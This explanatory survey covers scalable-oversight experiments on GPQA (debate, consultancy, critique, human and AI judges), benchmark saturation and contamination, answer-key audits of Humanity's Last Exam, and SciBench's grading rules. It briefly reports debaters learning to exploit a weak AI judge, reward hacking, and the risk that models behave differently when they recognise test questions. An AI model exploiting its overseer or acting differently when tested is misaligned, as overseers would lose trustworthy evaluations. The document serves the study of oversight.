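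Earlier experiments created the gap between judges and debaters artificially. They mostly used QuALITY, a set of questions about long stories, and hid the story from the judge, who saw only the passages that debaters chose to quote. With experienced human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time. A judge who could read the story would not have needed the debate, but there will be no such shortcut for a question beyond the judge's abilities. Bowman wanted a test in which "smart, careful, well-resourced judges still need to rely on the debaters". GPQA was that test, but in 2023 GPT-4 with search scored only 39% on it, and Bowman expected that full demonstrations would have to wait for better models.

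### The first trials with AI judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), a large Google DeepMind study, used GPQA in two of its nine tasks. The researchers kept the right answer and one random wrong answer for each question, so random guessing would score 50%. In one version, the debaters and the judge had the same information. In the other, only the debaters could read GPQA's expert explanation of the correct answer, and they could quote from it. The judges were AI models standing in for people. Gemini 1.5 Pro did the arguing, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

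The researchers compared debate with two alternatives. In the first, the judge answered the question directly. In the second, called consultancy, a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, and the judge could question the adviser.

Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but its advantage over leaving the judge to answer alone was much less clear. On the five text tasks where everyone had the same information, including plain GPQA, debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and left Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro doing worse than they did alone. When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but giving the judge the text helped more. Debate was therefore fairly good at passing on hidden information but did little to bridge a gap in ability, the gap GPQA was meant to test.

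The judges were part of the problem. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about a logic puzzle in which the strongest judge had decided wrongly, and traced 11 of the mistakes to errors in the judge's logic. Often the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the winner's argument, but the judge had failed to act on it.

Consultancy is also an easy baseline to beat, since a judge who always trusts an adviser that is wrong half the time will be right only half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at the cases where the adviser defended the answer it would have chosen itself. On the tasks without hidden information, it chose correctly 84% of the time, but judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, where an opponent argued against it, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected some right ones. That tradeoff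 may be worthwhile in training, because a reward that follows the adviser's opinion will reinforce the adviser's mistakes.

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) builds a measure around this concern. A judge's accuracy under consultancy depends on how often the experimenter makes the adviser argue for a falsehood, which is an arbitrary choice. The proposed alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better off a model is when it argues for the truth:

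$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model argues for that one. If the two are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their logs is log(0.8/0.6), or about 0.29, and training on the judge's verdicts would reward the model more for arguing for the true answer. If both are 0.8, the difference is zero, and training would reward either answer equally, even if the judge looked accurate with a mostly honest adviser. An experimenter can calculate this measure only with an answer key that shows which answer is true.

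### When debate and critique help

*GPT-3.5 judges can supervise GPT-4o debaters in capability asymmetric debates* also reports trying GPQA and abandoning it, because debate did not work on it without extra training and the dataset was too small to train a judge. Its small size is a drawback of using questions that cost $200 each.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examined when debate helps, testing pairs of models on code and logic tasks where a program supplies the answer key. One model proposed an answer, another criticised it, and a weaker one judged. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings where debate had no effect, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did far less checking when it had a critic. Removing the later rounds of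 rebuttal made no measurable difference, and one independent critique gave most of the benefit with less computation. Kenton and colleagues had also found that one round did as well as three.

*FindTheFlaws* (2025) includes a version of GPQA for testing critics directly. This version, GPQA Diamond Plus, contains 191 of the 198 Diamond questions, each with a correct solution in numbered steps and a flawed one that reaches a wrong answer. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts then tried to make the errors subtler, changing 165 drafts and accepting 33 as they were. The experts were asked to produce solutions that could convince a non-expert who had time to look up formulas and check the arithmetic.

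For the cousin question, a flawed solution might correctly find in step 1 that 1 copy in 100 is faulty, mistakenly use 1/8 in step 2, and then do the remaining arithmetic correctly to get 1 in 750. A critic that only calls the solution wrong will be right half the time by luck if half the solutions are flawed. Naming step 2 is much harder to do by luck and far more useful to a human judge, who may be able to check one step but not redo the whole problem. The weakness of this test is that it uses planted errors. The mistakes models make on their own, or would make if they were trying to deceive someone, could differ in kind.

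Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a cooperative alternative to debate on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions. They took cases where two strong models disagreed and one was right. The models looked for the premise or step that caused the disagreement, and after each exchange either model could adopt the other's answer. The discussion ended once they agreed. Weak AI judges reached 62.1% accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2% with ordinary debate. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so debate gave these judges essentially no help.

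It is less obvious that the 62.1% shows oversight. In Jiang and colleagues' analysis, a judge almost always accepts whatever the two stronger models agree on, so the judge adds little and the result depends mainly on whether the models persuade each other of the right answer. They assume that the models are honest and reason reliably, but if both models made the same mistake, the judge would accept it. This may be a good way to get right answers from trustworthy models, but we learn less from it about how to supervise models that might not be trustworthy.

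### Trials with people as judges

Human judges matter most, and GPQA is in one way better suited to testing them now than when it was released. The best models answer most of its questions correctly (OpenAI reports 92% for GPT-5.2), so models acting as debaters usually have a correct answer to explain. However, a judge with web access can now use a chatbot to answer the question. The recent trials with human judges have used material other than GPQA.

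*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. The debates covered 10 scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). A judge chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, and chose again. By design, about half the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

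Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single adviser, who was again as likely to be wrong as right, accuracy did not really change (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Combining several people's verdicts in a weighted vote gave the best result, 65.3%. The results for AI judges were mixed. When they had no mistaken belief to overcome, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to get worse, from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance.

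These results support debate between AI models as an aid to human judgment, but leave much room for improvement. Accuracy was 57.6%, where guessing between two statements would give 50%, and more than four judges in ten chose the false statement even after hearing a strong model argue against it. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar contrast between debate and a single adviser. Confidently wrong advisers sharply lowered the accuracy of an AI judge, GPT-4o, on claims about Covid and the climate, and the judge was more accurate with debate.

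Supervising a model that is usually right is worthwhile only if the judge does better than by simply believing it, a harder test that few methods face. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The participants could question an AI model that they knew was usually, but not always, right. They were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model, which took about seven minutes per question. The model alone was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

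Reading arguments for both sides first gave no significant benefit overall, but it did help when the model was wrong, and those are the cases supervision is meant to catch. In a second study, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, including when the answers were wrong.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier, more hopeful experiment, in which people with a chatbot had outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. They suggest this was partly because people knew some things the model didn't, so they could answer those questions themselves and trust the model on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models improve. It should hardly exist on GPQA-style questions if non-experts know as little as their 34% accuracy suggests, which is a good reason to use such questions for this kind of research.

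### From questions with a key to questions without one

The argument for relying on these experiments is that a non-expert judging a debate about a GPQA question has no more access to the answer than someone overseeing a model on a problem nobody has solved. If debate reliably leads such judges to the truth across many fields, it would be odd for it to stop working just because the experimenter doesn't know the answer either.

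GPQA keeps questions that a human expert can answer and explain, and Diamond keeps those on which the experts largely agreed, so most of them should have a true argument of manageable length. Bowman ends his slides by asking what happens if even the simplest argument for an answer is too complex for any judge. GPQA can't be used to find out, because humans have already answered its questions. It also includes few questions about whether a particular AI system is aligned with some goal, which Recchia and colleagues hope oversight will eventually help answer.

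Training also changes the models' incentives. Nearly all the debaters in these experiments were following a prompt, but oversight is supposed to supply a reward for training. A model trained against a judge will find whatever persuades that judge, as earlier experiments with reward models and human evaluators showed. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their results are only a proxy for debate used in training, and that their debaters may have been poor liars because developers had trained them to be honest. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which reinforcement learning with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy on mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another experiment from the same year, training by debate led to less reward hacking than training on ordinary AI feedback.

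In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied how people learn whom to trust. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. In the earlier conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned the difference, and the helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for the unhelpful one. When they did not see the answers, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but this difference was not reliable.

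An overseer working on questions without an answer key gets no such feedback. Mixing in questions from a set like GPQA could provide some, but that would help only if trust learned on one kind of question is a good guide on another. The scheme would fail if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test question. Carro and colleagues have a little evidence on the related question of whether a debate about one claim helps people judge a different claim on the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be chance.

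## What does a GPQA score show now?

A GPQA score can still distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but it can no longer rank the best models. In 2023, GPT-4 with a search engine scored 39%. In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3%, the top result on *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, where the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis publishes its own test runs. Vals AI, another benchmarking company, has archived the test as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

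Now that scores are this high, two uncertainties matter that hardly mattered at 39%. Some of the remaining errors may come from the answer key rather than the model, and models may have reached these scores by having seen the questions rather than by knowing the science.

### Three years of scores

Vals AI's archive, last updated on 1 September 2026, lists 138 models tested in the same way, so it is a good record of how GPQA scores have risen.

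| Model | Released | Diamond score | Questions missed, out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | 98.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 53 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 31.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 85.6% | 28.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% | 9 |

The half questions probably come from averaging, because Vals AI asks each question once on its own and once after five worked examples. The older GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, little better than guessing. The largest gain in the table, 23 points, came with o1, one of the first reasoning models.

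Written reasoning is less necessary for a high GPQA score than the table suggests. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from a list of options without writing anything. Given only the question and the options, Jev scored 78.3% on Diamond, higher than o1 in the table. Seven reasoning models averaged 88.3% with no limit on their written reasoning. Jev's score may reflect broad knowledge of science. Some of the questions may also have been in its training data, since they have been public since 2023.

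### Two points are four questions

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering any question of this kind correctly. Its score on 198 of them will still vary by luck, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{198}} \approx 0.0155$$

or about 1.5 percentage points. The usual 95% range therefore runs from 92% to 98%. Each question is worth half a point, so a model that leads by two points has answered four more questions correctly.

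Comparing two models on the same questions is somewhat more precise, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong matter. If model A gets four more right than model B, the evidence for A is strongest when they differ on only four questions and A gets all four right. Even that is weak evidence, because four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. If they differ on eight questions and A gets six of them right, the gap is still four, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. A gap must be at least six questions, or three percentage points, to pass the conventional 5% test, and a gap of exactly six passes only if A gets every question on which they differ right.

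Artificial Analysis probably averages several runs, since no whole number of correct answers out of 198 gives 96.3%. Averaging reduces the effect of luck in a model's answers, but the score still depends on which 198 questions are in the test.

The ten highest-scoring models on GPQA in Vals AI's archive are within 2.3 points of one another. Gemini 3.8 Flash leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two questions at less than a tenth of the price per token, but a two-question difference is not a good reason to choose one over the other.

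Akhtar and colleagues, whose study of 60 benchmarks included GPQA, put a number on this kind of crowding:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}$$

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. An S near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. The five best models in Vals AI's archive score between 93.94% and 95.45%, which gives S = 0.97, in the "very high" band.

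However, that figure depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who treat n questions as if there were only √n so that the size of a test does not dominate the result. Diamond's 198 questions therefore count as 14. With the ordinary standard error, S is 0.64, which they would call moderate. The practical conclusion is the same either way, because the gap of 1.5 points would have to be about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from noise.

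Developers usually announce their own GPQA scores, and the same arithmetic limits how well anyone can judge their honesty. Epoch AI compared published scores with its own runs for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers. The models were all released between 2023 and 2025. It found no significant differences. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI measured 84.5%. The largest gap in a developer's favour was for Llama 4 Maverick, for which Meta reported 69.8% and Epoch AI measured 67%.

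This is some evidence against gross inflation, but Epoch AI's standard errors were 2 to 3.2 points, so the comparison could only detect gaps of roughly 4 to 6 points or more. Seven of the eight published scores came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's, with an average difference of 1.1 points across the seven. That could be due to chance or to a slight tendency to report the better run. Settings affect scores far more, so a score means little if they aren't reported with it. In Vals AI's archive, Grok 4 Fast scores 85.4% with reasoning on and 62.1% with it off.

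### Where is the ceiling?

In the NYU essay, Rein also proposes treating the rate at which experts agree with the answer key (about 74% on the extended set) as a ceiling. A model that improves from 50% to 74% is presumably getting better at science, provided models master the sound questions first. To get from 74% to 90%, a model must also match the key on faulty questions, which requires predicting the question writer's mistakes.

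Rein estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions are sound. The share would be 100% if experts agreed with the question writer only for good reasons. But an expert can also choose the answer marked correct through mistaken reasoning, and so approve a bad question. Rein guesses that this is rare but did not measure it.

A competent person may still be able to answer a faulty question. The physics question mentioned earlier has a wrong coefficient in a formula as well as a misused term. A physicist told Rein that the intended answer was still recognisable because it had to have certain general properties. The highest achievable score can therefore exceed the share of flawless questions, and some of the score above Rein's 74% reflects ordinary expert judgment about what a badly worded question must mean.

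The scores themselves are evidence of where the ceiling is. If the answer key were wrong on 26% of Diamond questions, it would be wrong on about 51. A model that scores 96.3% misses only about seven questions, so it would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least 44 of those 51. Some of the wrong answers might be predictable mistakes, but it is hard to believe that most are. Either the key has few errors, or the models have learned the key, including its errors.

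Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in seven benchmarks using only the answers of 114 models. Item response theory comes from exam design, and it estimates the ability of the test-takers and the properties of each question together. Their version gives the probability that a model of ability θ matches the key:

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

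In this formula, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The floor c allows for guessing. The ceiling d is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model gives the keyed answer. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second fit is better. On a flagged question, the stronger a model is, the less likely it is to give the keyed answer.

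An analysis of 165 Diamond questions flagged six as suspect, or about 4%, compared with 32% of the hardest chat questions in RM-Bench, a test for reward models. At Diamond's rate of six in 165, about seven of the full 198 questions would be suspect, which is also how many GPT-6 Astra missed. This may be a coincidence, and the published figures do not show whether the missed questions are the suspect ones.

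No expert rechecked the six flagged questions. Land and Bikel assume that the answer keys are right and treat the flags as false alarms. They think weak models guess at random on these questions while strong models settle on a cleverly written wrong option, which produces the same pattern as a wrong key. Their data cannot distinguish between the two explanations. Two of the six questions require a judgment, such as the best next step in a drug-discovery project, so a dispute over the key seems quite possible. Three others barely crossed the threshold for being flagged.

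The method also cannot detect the errors most relevant to Rein's argument. If strong models match a wrong key, because the mistake is predictable or because they have memorised it, the question looks sound. The audit therefore supports a ceiling well above 74%, probably in the high nineties, but it cannot show how much of the rise in scores came from matching wrong keys.

### Have the models seen the questions?

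A model can match a wrong answer key by memorising it or by predicting the question writers' mistakes, and its answers look the same either way. Land and Bikel suggest treating unusually frequent agreement with wrong keys as a warning sign that a model may have trained on them. On preference benchmarks, one reward model agreed with 78% of the suspect keys, compared with 38% for its peers. Diamond's six suspect questions are too few for this test.

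*VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more direct approach by changing the questions. For a mathematics problem, a language model writes a small program that draws new numbers, fills in a template and computes the answer. A model should do about as well on the new versions if it understands the problem, and worse if it only remembers the old answer.

On AIME 2024, a well-known American mathematics competition, the average score of 16 models fell from 84.46% to 70.25% when the problems were rewritten, and every model did worse. On Beyond-AIME, which is at least as hard but has circulated less, the average fell by only about a point. Familiarity with the original problems is therefore a better explanation for the AIME drop than a flaw in the rewriting.

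The models' average score on GPQA Diamond was almost the same on the 198 original questions (79.27%) as on 871 variants (79.42%), and nine of the 16 models did slightly better on the variants. Taken at face value, this suggests that little of the score came from memory.

A program cannot compute the answers to these questions, so Cheng and colleagues had language models validate them. These validators may be more likely to approve variants that models find easy. If they share a misconception with the models being tested, the new answer key will contain it. Either effect would raise scores on the variants and could hide a real drop. Cheng and colleagues decline to use the GPQA result as a control for familiarity. Their 16 models date from 2025 or earlier, and none scored above 87% on the original questions, so the check does not cover models that now score near the ceiling.

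### Clues in the answer options

Multiple-choice options can reveal more than the one-in-four odds suggest. Writers often produce wrong options by changing one detail of the right one. Consider these four, with no question attached:

> (A) 4 m/s north  (B) 4 m/s south  (C) 9 m/s north  (D) 4 km/s north

Three of the answer options contain a 4, three point north and three are in metres per second. Only A has all three features, so it is a good guess even without reading the question.

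The standard test for such clues is to hide the question and see whether a model still beats chance. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) points out that beating chance this way can be harmless. A model shown four household objects, only one of which is recyclable, may guess that the question was about recycling and then answer it properly. The toolkit therefore asks three models to answer from the options alone and to guess the question. It reports a shortcut only if the answer is right and the guessed question is wrong. A judge model compares the guessed question with the real one, and its verdicts matched human labels about 82% of the time.

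Balepur and colleagues audited 12 benchmarks, including SuperGPQA but not GPQA, so their results give no figure for Diamond. Some indirect evidence suggests that obvious clues are rare in GPQA. Skilled non-experts saw the question and options and could use the web, but scored only nine points above chance on the extended set. Models may still pick up patterns that people miss.

The answer options also help a model that has read the question. In the earlier example about first cousins, the main term of the calculation gives 1 in 1,600 and the remaining term makes the disease slightly more likely, so a model can choose 1 in 1,400 without finishing the sum. A model that calculated 1 in 3,000 by mistake could reject that answer because it isn't listed, and try again. A scientist working on a new problem has no such list, so a GPQA score overstates how often a model would reach the answer unaided.

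Adding more wrong options is hard to do well. MMLU-Pro, a revision of an older general-knowledge test, includes extra options written by language models. Scores fell as intended, but Balepur and colleagues found that some of the new options were implausible and some questions now had several right answers.

### Humanity's Last Exam and its answer key

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is the best-known attempt at a harder replacement. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe its 2,500 public questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Nearly 1,000 people contributed the questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. Mathematics makes up 41% of them. About three quarters of the questions require a short exact answer, and the rest offer at least five options, which makes a correct guess less likely than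 on GPQA. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions.

Humanity's Last Exam also screened each contributed question by testing it on several leading models. A question that asked for an exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, since that might have been a lucky guess. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and human reviewers then chose from those. Because of this screening, early scores were low, with GPT-4o at 2.7% and o1 at 8.0%. GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, scored 25.3%.

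A filter like this lets through questions with wrong answer keys as well as hard questions, because a model that answers correctly will not match a wrong key. If 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up 2,100 of the 13,000 that passed, or 16%. Human reviewers were supposed to catch problems, but the organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full.

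In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse argued that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The HLE team responded with its own audits. It estimated from a sample of 200 questions across the whole exam that experts disagreed with the answer key 15.4% of the time, with a margin of about five points either way. For biology, chemistry and health, the team found a rate of about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

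They therefore attribute much of the dispute to method. Some answers come from a contributor's own laboratory experience, which outsiders cannot look up, and in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter. This is a fair objection to relying on a single reviewer. But even the lower figures are large for a test on which developers compete over a few points.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through the whole exam at the Chinese company Alibaba. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The number of revisions overstates the damage, because some changed only the worked solution, which plays no part in scoring. The effect on scores was substantial all the same:

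| Model | Original HLE | Revised HLE | Revised questions only, before | Revised questions only, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |

These figures are for text-only questions, and the last two columns cover only those where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or the answer. For GPT-5.2, the overall gain of 9.95 points is about 26% of the 38-point gain on the changed questions. This implies that the changes affect scoring on roughly a quarter of the text-only questions. Some changes repaired notation or supplied a missing condition rather than correcting a wrong answer.

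GPT-5.2 also scored higher on the repaired questions than on the whole exam (52.5% against 43.3%). This would be expected if many of them were never very hard and had passed the original filter because their answer keys were wrong.

The gains could also come from bias in the new answer key. Zhai and colleagues used leading models to propose repairs and check answers, although human experts made the final decisions. If the experts leaned towards the models' suggestions, the new key would inflate the models' scores. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, one of which is in the results, but that model's gain of 8.2 points was in line with the others.

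These are scores for models released by early 2026, and newer ones have probably passed them. HLE has so many disputed answers that it could stop being useful well before models score 100%. Its makers expect this and plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when it happens.

### Which part of the classic test to give up

In the May 2026 essay that declared GPQA saturated, Epoch AI argues from this history that new tests should give up at least one of the four features of the classic reasoning test, even though this takes more time and money. The four features are that the test uses only text, the tasks are short, the answers are easy to grade, and human experts do better than AI.

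Dropping the text-only format is the easiest option. At a retreat, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, photographed them, and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The answers are still easy to grade, and the best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI has no proper human baseline, but its informal trials suggest that people can do the task in under half an hour.

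Longer tasks can also be graded automatically. The essay suggests a series of card games such as Magic: The Gathering, where a player has to learn from one game to the next, or writing a C compiler that works as well and as efficiently as the ones people use. But longer tasks may not stay difficult for models. On one test of keeping track of very long texts, Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80%, while earlier models had scored below 40%.

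Tests can also use tasks that experts don't know how to do. The open mathematics problems described earlier are one example, and they can still be graded automatically.

The remaining option, and the only one of the four that does without an answer key, is to accept answers that are hard to grade. The essay recommends relying on professions whose members already judge one another's work, for example by asking whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a short-story contest. Its precedent is the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. They could do so because the olympiad had spent decades refining how to mark proofs. Few other fields have such settled criteria, and a panel of judges cannot mark the thousands of attempts that a training run produces.

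## How does SciBench test scientific calculation?

SciBench is a set of university problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics, each with a single number as its answer. Unlike GPQA, it gives the model no options to check a result against. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) argued in *SCIBENCH* that most science tests of the time needed little more than basic arithmetic, whereas university courses need calculus, differential equations and a lot of error-prone calculation.

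SciBench is almost certainly too easy for the best models now. It is still useful for studying what goes wrong when a program marks calculations, because its rules are simple and many of its answers can be checked by hand.

### Ten textbooks and seven exams

The 869 problems come from ten widely used textbooks, with 291 from physics, 269 from chemistry and 309 from mathematics. A typical problem describes a cup of coffee that cools from 200°F to 190°F in its first minute in a 70°F room, and asks when it will reach 150°F. The answer is 6.07 minutes. Figures accompany 177 of the problems, usually those from the calculus book or the introductory physics book.

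Wang and colleagues avoided problems that were easy to find online as text. Seven people copied the problems they chose from textbook PDFs using text-recognition software, which made it less likely that a model from 2023 had trained on them. But the textbooks are standard ones, and in July 2023 the project's account on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, xw27 (2023), posted the whole collection as *scibench*. A model trained since then may well have seen the questions with their answers.

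Wang and colleagues kept a separate set of 103 problems from seven university exams closed, which was meant to make it less likely to leak into training data. This set is a different kind of test, though, because the exams cover data mining, machine learning and differential equations, some questions are multiple-choice or true/false, and the researchers graded the answers with the instructors' marking schemes.

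### What a 5% tolerance lets through

For the textbook problems, Wang and colleagues stored each answer as a decimal (√2/π becomes 0.450) and put the unit in a separate field. The checker accepts any number within 5% of the reference answer.

Their main example concerns a black body, an idealised glowing object, at 298 K, which is about room temperature. How does its output at 450 nanometres (blue light) compare with its output at 700 nanometres (red light)? Planck's law gives

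$$\frac{\rho_1}{\rho_2} = \left(\frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}\right)^5 \times \frac{e^{hc/\lambda_2 kT} - 1}{e^{hc/\lambda_1 kT} - 1}$$

Here λ₁ is 450 nm, λ₂ is 700 nm, T is the temperature, and h, c and k are physical constants. The exponent comes to 68.97 for red and 107.29 for blue. Both exponentials are so large that subtracting 1 makes no difference, which leaves

$$9.11 \times e^{-38.32} \approx 2.08 \times 10^{-16}$$

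The textbook has 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, presumably because of rounding in intermediate steps. With a 5% tolerance, the checker should accept anything from 1.995 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.205 × 10⁻¹⁶.

| What the solver does | Answer (× 10⁻¹⁶) | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses precise constants | 2.08 | Yes |
| Takes the temperature as 298.15 K | 2.12 | Yes |
| Rounds h, c and k to three figures | 1.94 | No |
| Rounds the temperature to 300 K | 2.68 | No |
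| Cubes the ratio of wavelengths instead of taking the fifth power | 0.86 | No |
| GPT-4's published attempt, working in words | 4.39 | No |

The method in the third row is correct, and many students would round the constants the same way. But the answer depends on the exponential of 38.32, so an error of only 0.13% in that exponent changes the result by 5%.

Other problems have the opposite fault and let wrong answers pass. In one problem from a third-party copy of SciBench on Hugging Face, an electric heater warms 82.5 grams of water, initially at 300 K, for 100 seconds, and the model has to find the final temperature. The reference answer is 322 K, and the checker accepts anything from about 306 to 338 K. The heater's power is the square of the current times the resistance. A model that fails to square the current gets 313 K, a rise of 13 degrees instead of 22, and still passes. This happens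 because the tolerance is a percentage of the whole final temperature, including the 300 K given in the question, rather than of the rise.

### The power of ten as a unit

Wang and colleagues treat the power of ten as part of the unit to avoid numerical overflow. For example, they store 2.2 × 10⁻³¹ m as the number 2.2 with the unit "10⁻³¹ m". This also suits their prompt, which asks for three decimal places, because 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ would otherwise become 0.000.

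The prompt also states that the problem will specify the unit and that the answer should leave it out. In the Hugging Face copy, one question asks how many haemoglobin molecules carry the oxygen in a litre of blood, in units of 10²¹. The expected answer is 1.11. The model is therefore given the order of magnitude, and working that out is often what shows whether someone has understood the problem.

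In the black-body problem, the unit would be 10⁻¹⁶, so a solver who inverts the ratio and gets 4.8 × 10¹⁵ can tell from the unit that something is wrong. Worse, a checker that compares only the 2.10 would accept an answer that blue output is 2.1 times red output, which is wrong by sixteen powers of ten. In GPT-4's published attempt, the last step gives a ratio of about 4.39 but the final answer is 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the exponent may have come from the unit. Lucky guesses are a smaller worry, since a blind guess between 1 and 10 would pass only about 2–4% of the time.

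The rule also has gaps, at least in the Hugging Face copy, where one reference answer is written as 0.0000226 cubic metres per mole. A model that followed the instruction to give three decimal places would answer 0.000 and be marked wrong.

Some problems in the copy are simply faulty:

- The reference answer for the chance that an electron crosses a thin barrier is 0.8. The exact formula gives 0.845, which is just outside the tolerance.
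- A question about how far a plumb line deviates from the vertical asks for seconds of arc, then tells the model to answer in minutes. The reference answer, 6, is in minutes.
- A chemistry problem gives an activation energy of 50 joules per mole, at which warming from 273 to 298 K would speed the reaction up by 0.2%. The reference answer, 0.15, makes sense only for something like 50 kilojoules.

The best honest score on SciBench is therefore below 100%, though it isn't clear how far below.

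### The scores of 2023 and 2024

GPT-4 had the best average in the paper, 43.22%, when it saw worked examples and wrote Python programs to do its calculations. The percentages for the individual textbooks imply 252 correct answers out of 583 problems. Wang and colleagues probably set aside most of the other text-only problems as worked examples. On the problems with figures, the best score was 13.8%, by a version of GPT-4 that received a caption and any text extracted from the image.

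| Model | Step by step, no examples | Step by step, with examples | Python, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28.5% | 30.4% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 42.4% | 39.5% | 28.5% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 12.2% | 12.0% | 19.9% |
| Claude 2 | 13.9% | 15.3% | 14.9% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 1.9% | 8.4% | 5.1% |

Using Python raised GPT-4's score by 13 points and lowered GPT-4-Turbo's by 11. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo may have become worse at understanding programs, but they don't test this directly. The two models' best scores were only five problems apart. GPT-4 was far ahead when both models used Python, but GPT-4-Turbo was ahead when neither did.

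The paper gives two figures for GPT-4's average on the exams, 51.57% and 57.54%. The first is the average over all seven exams in the paper's table of scores when GPT-4 reasoned step by step. The second probably leaves out the last exam, a differential equations final on which GPT-4 got 15 points out of 95, since the average without it is about 57.5%. On the two data mining exams, students averaged 80% and 73%, while GPT-4 got 64% and 43%.

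### Sorting the mistakes into ten skills

Wang and colleagues also studied why models failed. Two students marked where GPT-3.5's incorrect solutions went wrong, producing 112 annotations. With help from GPT-4, the team reduced these to ten skills that a model might lack: breaking a problem down, spotting assumptions, spatial perception, causal reasoning, deduction, abstract reasoning, scientific literacy, turning steps into code, logical reasoning and calculation. GPT-3.5 then assigned each incorrect solution to one of the ten skills. People checked its labels and discarded about 20% of them.

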